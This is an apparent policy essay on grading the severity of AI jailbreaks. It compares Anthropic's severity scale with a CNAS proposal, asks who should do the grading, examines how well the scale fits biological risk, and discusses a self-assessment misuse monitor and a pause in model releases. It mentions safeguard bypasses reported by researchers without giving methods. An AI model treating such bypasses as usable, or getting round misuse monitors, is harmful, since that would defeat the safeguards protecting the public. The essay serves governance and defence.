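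Anthropic could give capability gain more weight or require a minimum capability gain for each level. Either change would need evidence about how much harm real jailbreaks have done, and very little of that evidence exists. Until there is more, companies should probably publish the four scores next to the level, so readers can see whether a "high" rating came from a dangerous ability or just from a well-known prompt.

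### Who should do the grading

Anthropic wrote its scale so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Anthropic also describes developers using the scale to decide which reports to handle first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that developers will play down severity. In June, Anthropic itself said that the jailbreak of its own model was minor, so their worry applies here even though Anthropic was probably right.

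CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide what to make public. These agencies have access to classified information about attackers and no commercial interest in the result. But a government that dislikes a company could overstate the severity of jailbreaks of its models, and an agency that uses hacking tools may want to keep some flaws secret. Companies that report a jailbreak of a rival's model have interests too. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and helped to draft the severity scale.

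Much of the grading doesn't have to depend on opinion. A competent laboratory with the report could quickly test whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5. On June 12, Anthropic and the government each had a view about this, but there was no neutral body to run the test. An independent laboratory could run the comparison, try the jailbreak on harder problems, and publish the scores with reasons, while the government would still decide what to do about them.

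Before anyone relies on a severity scale, its sponsors should test whether different people reach the same ratings with it. They could ask assessors from several companies, CAISI and a university to rate the same 20 old jailbreak reports independently. If the ratings were usually within one level of each other, the scale would be useful even with imperfect weights. If Anthropic's staff gave CJS-0 to reports that CAISI's staff gave CJS-3, using the same scale would only hide their disagreement about severity.

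### Biology

Anthropic designed its scale for hacking, and several parts of it would work badly for biological weapons. For example, the capability gain axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. In biology, a jailbreak that made thousands of novices moderately competent might be the worst kind, even if it didn't help experts.

Breadth would also need a different meaning for biology. A hacker can use one technique against many targets, so Anthropic counts targets and types of attack. Someone making a pathogen has one project with many steps, and a jailbreak that helps with every step is more dangerous than one that answers a few questions about each of ten pathogens. Anthropic does mention that a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack, but for biology this would need to be the main test. Ease of weaponization measures the effort of turning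 a technique into a running attack, which is computer work in hacking but mostly laboratory work in biology.

The Log4Shell reasoning carries over least well. When everyone learned about Log4Shell, attackers lost their advantage and defenders got a patch. If everyone learned how to make a dangerous virus, the world would be in much greater danger, even though a jailbreak that revealed the method would have a capability gain of zero. That score would be correct for the jailbreak, but it would not mean the subject had become safe.

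CNAS's axes fit biology better because they measure how dangerous the answers are and allow for several fields. Its graders would still have trouble checking whether an answer was correct, since they can't safely make the pathogen to find out. They would need specialists to read the answers, and the specialists might disagree.

### Developments since July

Fable 5's safeguards held up in the July tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If the government keeps testing before each release, a report three days after a release should be less likely to surprise Anthropic or the government.

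The idea of a severity scale has spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic's main competitors, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that resembles CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). If several companies published grades for jailbreaks of their own models, including severe ones, that would show real adoption.

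A severity scale doesn't help if nobody applies it to a report. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's models still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and people from the CERT group at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. Perhaps Anthropic would grade the jailbreak as CJS-0 and has decided not to fix it. If so, replying with the grade and the reasons would settle much of the complaint, or at least give the researcher something to dispute.

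Anthropic has meanwhile tried to catch more of the misuse that its classifiers let through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic has used it since June and says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

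Suppose 10,000 out of ten million conversations are potentially harmful. The method would flag 7,800 of them, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but much too inaccurate for closing accounts automatically.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a model. These positions are compatible because a company can reject a forced recall over a single finding and still decide that its filters aren't ready for a more capable model. But by pausing, Anthropic concedes part of the government's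 point, that people should tolerate less failure in safeguards when the model behind them is stronger.

A severity scale could give the pause a definite end. Anthropic could promise, for example, to release the next model only after outside experts had attacked it for a set number of hours without finding a jailbreak above CJS-2. It could also let someone else assign the grades. Without a condition like that, outsiders will have to take the company's word that the filters have improved enough.
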